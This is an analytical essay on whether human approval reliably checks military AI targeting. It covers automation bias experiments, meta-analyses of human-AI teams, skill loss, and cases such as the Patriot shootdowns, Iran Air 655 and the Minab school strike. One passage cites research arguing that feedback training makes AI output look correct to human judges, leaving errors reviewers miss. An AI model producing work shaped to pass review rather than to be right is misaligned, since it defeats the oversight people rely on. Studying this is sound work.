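*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. But people can also accept wrong advice without being biased. Some errors are rare, well hidden or checked in a hurry, and a careful person would accept many of them too.

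People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's judgements, which usually reduces errors, increased the misses in that experiment. A majority vote amplifies a mistake that each person makes more than half the time. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority of them misses about 65%. Adding a second and third operator may therefore not fix a check that one operator performs badly.

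Some of this is rational. Signal detection theory describes how people should pick out a signal from noise, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check an AI's work. In simplified form, a checker should object only when:

likelihood ratio > [P(machine right) / P(machine wrong)] × [cost of a false objection / cost of an accepted error]

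The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the advice were wrong than if it were right. With the same weight of 19, the threshold is 1 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and 5.2 when 1% are. Suppose the evidence for right and wrong advice follows two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, which makes errors fairly easy to see. The best policy then accepts 16% of the wrong recommendations in the first case and 43% in the second. Even with this ideal supervisor, cutting the software's errors to a fifth only about halves the wrong attacks, from 0.8% to 0.4% of recommendations.

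Operators also miss errors because they lack time. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to compare a recommendation with maps and earlier footage. An eight-hour shift allows 240 proper checks. If the software produces 1,000 recommendations in that shift, the operator can check 24% of them properly and has to accept the rest without a proper check. Even if a proper check catches 90% of errors, the operator accepts about 78% of all errors. Faster software increases that share unless more operators are added.

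A human check is also weaker when the operator and the software rely on the same information. If netting over a truck makes it look like a rocket launcher to the software, it may also look like one to an operator who sees the same frame. The operator may still treat the agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a launcher and a truck are equally likely at first, and an image favors a launcher by 4 to 1. If the software and the operator had seen different images, each with those odds, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of a launcher. If they saw the same image, the probability may still be close to 80%.

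Radiologists seem to mistakenly treat an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which they did this and also gave the prediction too little weight. The AI predictions did not improve their average performance. A person can therefore misjudge what agreement with a machine means and still underuse the machine's advice.

Finally, wrong output can look plausible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human feedback optimises its work to look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss. These errors may also differ from the ones people make, and reviewers with a lot of work to check have less time to find them. The paper is about AI-written research, and its argument applies better to a language model that writes a justification for each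 target than to a small classifier that draws a box around a truck.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). If people checking targets also missed 56% of errors, and the software erred in 5% of cases, the joint formula implies that 2.8% of recommendations would lead to a wrong attack. Rating videos is very different from choosing targets, but these reviewers were experts in their subject.

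Some weapons could be designed to send people only the doubtful cases, which saves time but concentrates the difficulties of human checking in those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance. On those questions, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

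### Errors of action and errors of omission

Psychologists call accepting a wrong recommendation an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose the software flags schools and hospitals near a target but overlooks 5% of them. If operators who see no flag look for themselves only 20% of the time, they will miss 4% of the schools and hospitals. This can lead to a wrong attack even though the operator accepted no bad advice.

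Errors of omission are probably harder to study and correct. A wrong recommendation gives the operator something on the screen to question, but when the system fails to flag something, the operator sees the same screen as if the street were empty. A log of the recommendations that operators approved or rejected will not include these omissions.

Experience may protect people against following a system's bad advice, but not against missing problems the system fails to flag, which are called errors of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. An experienced operator may know enough to reject bad advice, but may also have learned from many uneventful hours that no alert usually means no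 problem. The two studies cover different professions, so they show only that experience does not reliably protect people.

### A test of 9,000 people in nine countries

Most experiments on automation bias have involved small groups and civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults on a military task. They surveyed 1,000 people each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

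Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer, except in an average of one round in nine, when they got neither the advice nor the chance to change. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

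People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the rate varied with a score for familiarity, experience and knowledge of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the lowest score, rose to 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid its advice, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are better calibrated.

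The curve alone does not prove this, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The experiment gave right and wrong advice about equally often, so with two possible answers the advice carried no information, and participants would have done best to ignore it. They had no way to know that, and those who heard that the adviser had been extensively tested had a sensible reason to listen. The accuracy of the changes is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the algorithm's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

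The participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has little basis for rejecting advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### The West Point experiment

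In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a very small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets who responded with the 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

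Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Rounds counted | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | Five practice rounds each | 52% | 77% |
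| Changed answer | All rounds with advice (6,254 and 2,072) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed to follow wrong AI advice | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong (1,592 and 516) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changed to follow wrong AI advice, adjusted | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice (870 for both groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change after right AI advice | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong (1,592 and 516) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

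The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians and were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also give overall switching rates of 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets. These were evidently calculated differently, but the ratio between the groups is similar. By this measure, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. The civilians' rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group.

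The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and there was no wrong recommendation to follow. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were roughly twice as high, at 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI.

These figures are too low for the joint formula because they count only people who changed their answer. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the machine would also let the error through. In practice, cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft and civilians 48%. If they did equally badly in the easier rounds, the wrong answer would have stood about 31% of the time for cadets (23% plus 8%) and 66% for civilians (48% plus 18%). This rough estimate suggests that a check by cadets would have let through nearly a third of the machine's errors, rather than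 a twelfth.

The figures for algorithm aversion have the opposite problem. They count everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, which seems to include people whose answer was already right. If half the advice was correct, about 90% of people in both groups "rejected" it by this measure, which is implausibly high. If we again use the practice scores to exclude people who probably agreed from the start, civilians rejected about four-fifths of the correct advice that contradicted them. Cadets rejected perhaps half, although that estimate rests on only about 60 rounds and could be well off. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second may result from how they counted.

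Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation only limited support. Cadets scored much higher on background in AI, but once the researchers took group membership into account, neither that score nor the practice score predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differ in other ways. The cadets are mostly men at one American institution, while the civilians come from nine countries and are mostly women. The two surveys are three years apart, and public use of AI grew greatly in between. They reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. This is true, but less so of deciding whether to trust an algorithm.

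Cadets may also differ from the officers who approve attacks. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Paul Lushenko describes surveys from late 2023 of nearly 100 senior officers and nearly 500 cadets in university training programmes. The cadets were more willing than the officers to work with AI that misidentifies more targets, particularly if it contributed most to the mission. Those surveys measured attitudes, whereas the West Point experiment measured what people did. However, the experiment was still conducted in a survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and put nobody's life at risk.

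The experiment also does not test two of the main difficulties. It could not measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. About half the advice was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how people behave after a system has been right 99 times in a row.

### Do better machines make worse supervisors?

The oldest evidence for this claim comes from experiments that vary the degree of automation, from software that gathers information to software that chooses and carries out actions. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 of them, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting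 an action (+0.68 and −0.90), though these figures come from six experiments at most. Software makes that move when it goes beyond marking vehicles on a map and recommends a target to attack.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the choice of 18 studies for the analysis was reasonable, but doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex work, where behaviour is essentially unpredictable. The objection has some force for a command post with many people and systems. The experiments also measured how well people took over a task after a breakdown, a different skill from spotting one bad recommendation among many good ones.

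A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This directly supports the claim that people supervise more accurate machines less carefully.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI together do better than either alone. It measured effects using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

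| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The last two rows of the table fit the claim about supervisors, since people improved the results of a weaker machine but worsened those of a stronger one.

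Two of the experiments show how this can happen. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People would get the same combined result if they followed the AI in about 78% of cases, chosen at random, and their own judgement in the rest. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's could not have raised their accuracy above 81%, so these people must have had some sense of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a machine.

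Later work qualifies these results but does not overturn them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it looked only at its studies from 2022 and 2023. People may have been learning to work with AI, or newer systems may have been easier to work with. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found better joint results where people received feedback and explanations.

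The largest update does not show a lasting improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, from 171 results). Without the outlying experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Few of these experiments resemble military work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces as limited.

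The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that people tend to add less to machines as the machines improve, and that a human check often lowers overall accuracy once the machine is more accurate than the person. There is much less support for the stronger claim that a better machine leaves the joint result no better. In the 2024 analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (+0.74 over people alone). The fall from 1.0% to 0.9% in the earlier example is possible, but nothing in these studies suggests that it is typical.

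A negative g also does not show that armed forces should remove the operator. Most of these experiments count every mistake equally, but attacking a bus is worse than missing a truck. If a machine erred in 5% of its recommendations, an operator who accepted 10% of those errors and rejected 10% of the right recommendations would look like a failure in such an experiment, but would still prevent 45 wrong attacks in every 1,000 recommendations.

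The meta-analyses also compare experiments with different people and tasks, rather than following the same operators as their machine improves. Such a study would be hard to run because errors would be rare. If a targeting system errs in 1% of cases, researchers would need about 10,000 recommendations to observe 100 errors, which would show how often operators accept wrong recommendations only to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers could save time by planting more errors, but then errors would no longer be rare.

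## How the attributes weakened in real operations

A weapon can become less trustworthy after it is fielded, even if nobody alters it. Its users lose skills they no longer practise, use it in conditions it wasn't tested in, and come to assume that someone else is checking. These changes take months or years, too long for most experiments, so much of the evidence about them comes from accidents.

### Skills that fade

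In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave operators to do the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators lose that skill without practice, and they get little practice when the automation works. Taking over is also harder than routine control, because the plant is usually behaving abnormally by then. The first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, but their successors would not have that advantage. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which people hardly ever have to take over, may need the greatest investment in training.

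*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured such a loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

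Lost skill may not explain all of this. In the later period the doctors also did 734 examinations with AI, which raised their total workload by about three-quarters, and tired doctors find less. The study also did not assign patients to the two periods at random. But each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and if three months of AI help in some examinations can weaken the skills of doctors that experienced, a drone pilot who has always had software to steer the final dive may never learn to steer it unaided.

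Skill loss does not by itself make automation a bad bargain. Suppose a drone's guidance fails on a share f of flights, and the pilot then saves the flight with probability h. The share of flights lost is:

f × (1 − h)

If better guidance cuts its failure rate, f, from 10% to 1%, while lack of practice cuts the share of failures from which pilots recover, h, from 80% to 40%, losses still fall from 2% of flights to 0.6%. But if an enemy learns to defeat the guidance on every flight, f rises to 100%, and losses are 20% with practised pilots and 60% with unpractised ones. An armed force's record could therefore improve for years while the force becomes more vulnerable to a single enemy discovery.

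### Use beyond the tested conditions

Change control catches alterations to a weapon but misses new ways of using it, because these don't change the parts list. Each departure from the tested conditions may also seem to justify the next. Suppose a weapon fails 1% of the time in the tested conditions and 5% of the time in a new setting. A unit that tries it there 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, and may conclude that the limit on its use was too cautious.

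Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, calls the gradual departure of daily practice from written rules "practical drift". His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Over almost three years of patrols, the Army's helicopter crews and the Air Force had developed different habits. The helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it. Inside the zone, they kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for outside it. These habits had caused no trouble for so long that nobody had reason to question them. On the day of the shootdown, the fighter pilots sent an identification query that the helicopters were not set up to answer.

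### Responsibility that nobody holds

Adding reviewers can weaken a check if each relies on the others. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of wrong targets. If five people share the job and each catches only 20% because the other four are also looking, together they catch 67%, assuming their errors are independent. When all five miss a wrong target, each can truthfully say that it passed four other reviews.

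In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that control in automated systems is spread across many people and machines, but blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver.

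Elish's argument is compatible with the idea that nobody ends up responsible. Before an error, nobody feels responsible for catching it. Afterwards, the organisation either blames whoever was closest to the controls or finds that so many people contributed that it blames no one. Neither outcome gives anyone a strong reason to fix the rest of the system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects. The system can recommend an attack to the crew or, in automatic mode, launch unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

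On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of its board of inquiry (2004). The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter, given the actual threat from Iraq.

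The crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The Patriot sent a coded query to check whether the object was friendly and received no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

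The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq, and had not taught them to spot false alarms. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's two crew members. The board believed that if the operators had waited, the jet's changing flight path would probably have caused the software to reclassify it.

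Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile that damaged it but hurt nobody. On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that commanders had tried to prevent a second accident by keeping launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch without a human action. When the false ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". That order was the human action meant to be a safeguard, but the battery was still in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, without the officer making a separate decision to shoot.

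| Step | What went wrong | Attribute that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria made a jet look like a missile | Competence of the software |
| Identification | No reply from the Tornado; simpler codes not loaded | Reliability of the link between jet and battery |
| Wider picture | Communications equipment still in transit | Reliability, because the battery was not in its intended operating conditions |
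| Crew's decision | Trained to trust the system, not to recognise false alarms | Competence of the people and machine together |
| Second shootdown | "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Competence of the people and machine together |
| Before the war | Known classification faults left uncorrected | Possibly integrity of the makers and buyers |

The last row is based on the judgement of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents at the Army's request and described them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley says operational tests had exposed unreliable classification well before the war, but the developers and the Army had not dealt with it adequately. This was a failure to act on bad news, but it does not prove that anyone lied. The table omits technical integrity because no inquiry found tampering.

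The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had done its main job well, engaging all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. But its designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq it operated among coalition aircraft that flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had wrongly flagged one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The board noted that with about 60 batteries tracking so many flights, even very rare failures could kill friendly crews.

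The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and improving identification and the links between air-defence systems. The Army revised the software and added more advanced crew training. Hawley still regarded training as a weak point 14 years later. A crew that spends most of its time on routine drills gets little practice at questioning the machine's output.

### Iran Air 655

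On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly measured the aircraft's height, speed and transponder signals but did not identify it as an airliner. The crew had to make that judgement, and they got it wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but the investigation supports only part of that account.

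The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The investigators compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded.

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending, below 8,000 feet | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
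| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a civilian-type code |

The false military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed the identification equipment at Flight 655 near the airport, but the area it was receiving signals from did not move with the plane. About a minute and a half later, it may still have been picking up signals from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas. A sailor also looked in an airline timetable but failed to find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

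Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later evidence to fit that identification. The investigators called this pattern "scenario fulfillment" and named stress, concentration on one task and unconscious distortion of data as likely causes. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

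The technology was partly to blame. The large screens in the ship's command centre did not show height. During a gun battle, a crew member had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending. The official review recommended showing height on the large screens. The data was reliable, but the crew and the displays together were not competent to interpret it in the time available.

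The Vincennes case is close to the reverse of the Patriot shootdowns. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, while the Patriot crew trusted a machine that had misclassified a jet. A rule to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made matters worse in Kuwait, and a rule to trust it less would have done the opposite.

The official account has its own weaknesses, because the Navy was investigating itself. The public version left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, who had endorsed the report as the country's top military officer, acknowledged this in 1992. The defense secretary decided against disciplining anyone.

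### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is a decision-support system. It gathers information about possible targets and proposes ways to strike them, and people decide whether to strike. According to Hudson, the Pentagon made it a formal long-term programme in March 2026.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's use in the war at a Palantir conference. By his account, relayed in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents within Maven, even though President Trump had, the day before the war began,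 ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology.

The United States and Israel opened the campaign on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is one target every 86 seconds. Pentagon figures show 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Hudson gives a total of 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them.

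Much of the gain in speed comes from needing fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. If each team had to process 1,000 targets in 24 hours with everyone on duty throughout, the older team could spend 48 hours of work on each target and the newer one 29 minutes. Most of those 48 hours probably went on moving information between offices, which software does better, but some may have gone on noticing that a file was out of date.

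People also had to make fewer fresh judgements than the pace of strikes suggests. Drawing on interviews with former military leaders, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual process in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. For fixed sites, analysts build target lists over years or decades, and military lawyers scrutinise them. Reviewers then recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. In that account, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so "generating" 1,000 targets may largely have meant sorting and prioritising sites already on a list.

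### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 182.

Within a week, early American damage assessments indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). The US government had still not admitted responsibility in October. The intended target appears to have been an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base next door. The school stood in the same walled compound and had once been part of the base, according to an Associated Press assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

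There is broad agreement that the target data was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the building's watchtowers were gone and that it now had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when the coding reached Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

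One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: the analyst's note was missed, and systems did not communicate with each other. The target record is a difficult case for technical integrity, which guards against unauthorised changes, because the record was wrong through a lack of updating rather than tampering.

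The role of AI is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month that Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI would probably not have made the mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

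In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon inquiry that found AI partly to blame for the Minab strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline overstates the findings by naming only AI. Officials involved in the inquiry said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

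The finding of overreliance on AI describes how people behaved. It does not show that Maven chose the school or that software misidentified it, and no other public evidence shows either. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

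If both accounts are accurate, the users thought the software was checking the data and the company thought the users were, which is an error of omission. Whether Maven failed in competence depends on whether spotting stale data was part of its stated task. Palantir has since added a feature that rereads the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This shows that the check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

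Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These older figures measure how well the software recognises objects in images, so they are of little help in explaining Minab, where the main failure was a label that people had entered years earlier.

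The Pentagon has not let outsiders test any of this. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN, and a US official attributed the later delay to failures going back years, with several layers of possible missteps. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to keep the report from the public until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). It does not appear to have come out by early December.

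Blame for the strike is disputed. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places it in a series of American errors. A strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before Project Maven began, and another strike there killed 10 civilians in 2021. This history is a good reason not to treat AI as the main cause of mistaken strikes, but it doesn't settle whether a faster process makes such mistakes more frequent or lets one bad record affect more strikes before anyone notices. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

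### What three cases can show

In these cases, trained crews fired on incorrect information from a machine, other trained crews misread correct information, and a large targeting organisation left a correction unread for years. This is enough to refute the claim that human approval reliably prevents wrong attacks.

These three accidents cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators seldom study attacks that go well. Inquiries might find that the operators were rushed in all three. But if operators were also rushed in 90% of successful attacks, there would be a 73% chance that three successful attacks chosen at random were all rushed too, so the finding would reveal very little about the cause. Only the Patriot case has even a rough count of the opportunities for failure, which is the 41,000 sorties flown by friendly aircraft. Even there, nobody has counted how often a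 crew correctly overruled the software.

The military also leaves some failures unacknowledged, and an analyst who counts only acknowledged errors will miss them. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises reporting by The Intercept and Airwars on a raid in which Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack. The two friends were killed and the labourer lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

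Comparing periods before and after a system is introduced avoids relying on individual accidents, but other conditions can change at the same time. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. American strikes and civilian deaths there both rose after Maven was introduced. But Bureau of AI notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise, and more strikes would probably have killed more civilians with or without Maven. To isolate Maven's effect, a study would need at least to compare civilian deaths per strike for similar strikes under similar rules.

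The cases also provide little evidence about skill loss. The Patriot crews lacked skills because they had never been trained in them, and staff cuts at Central Command reduced the number of reviewers rather than their ability. There is better evidence for drift and diffused responsibility, from the Patriot's use in skies crowded with friendly aircraft and from the reported expectations about Maven.

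Better evidence would come from reviewing a random sample of attacks, including those nobody had complained about. If reviewers examined 299 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran and found no wrong target, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the strikes had a wrong target, which could still mean almost 130 strikes.

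## Design and training that keep human and machine performance matched

Persuading operators to trust a machine more makes them accept more of its advice, both good and bad. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the weapon performs in the situation at hand. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that measuring calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance, as well as asking people how much they trust it.

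A simple measure of how well people can tell when to trust a machine is the gap between how often they accept its right advice and how often they accept its wrong advice. Someone who accepts 85% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice has a gap of 30 percentage points. If a training course raises these figures to 95% and 65%, the person trusts the machine more but is no better at telling when to trust it, because the gap is still 30 points.

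### Military efforts to build trust

The US Air Force wants pilots to work with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are semi-autonomous and carry no crew. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, sees simulations and exercises as the next step. Kendall said that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time". Making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will also take new doctrine, training and permissions, according to Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*

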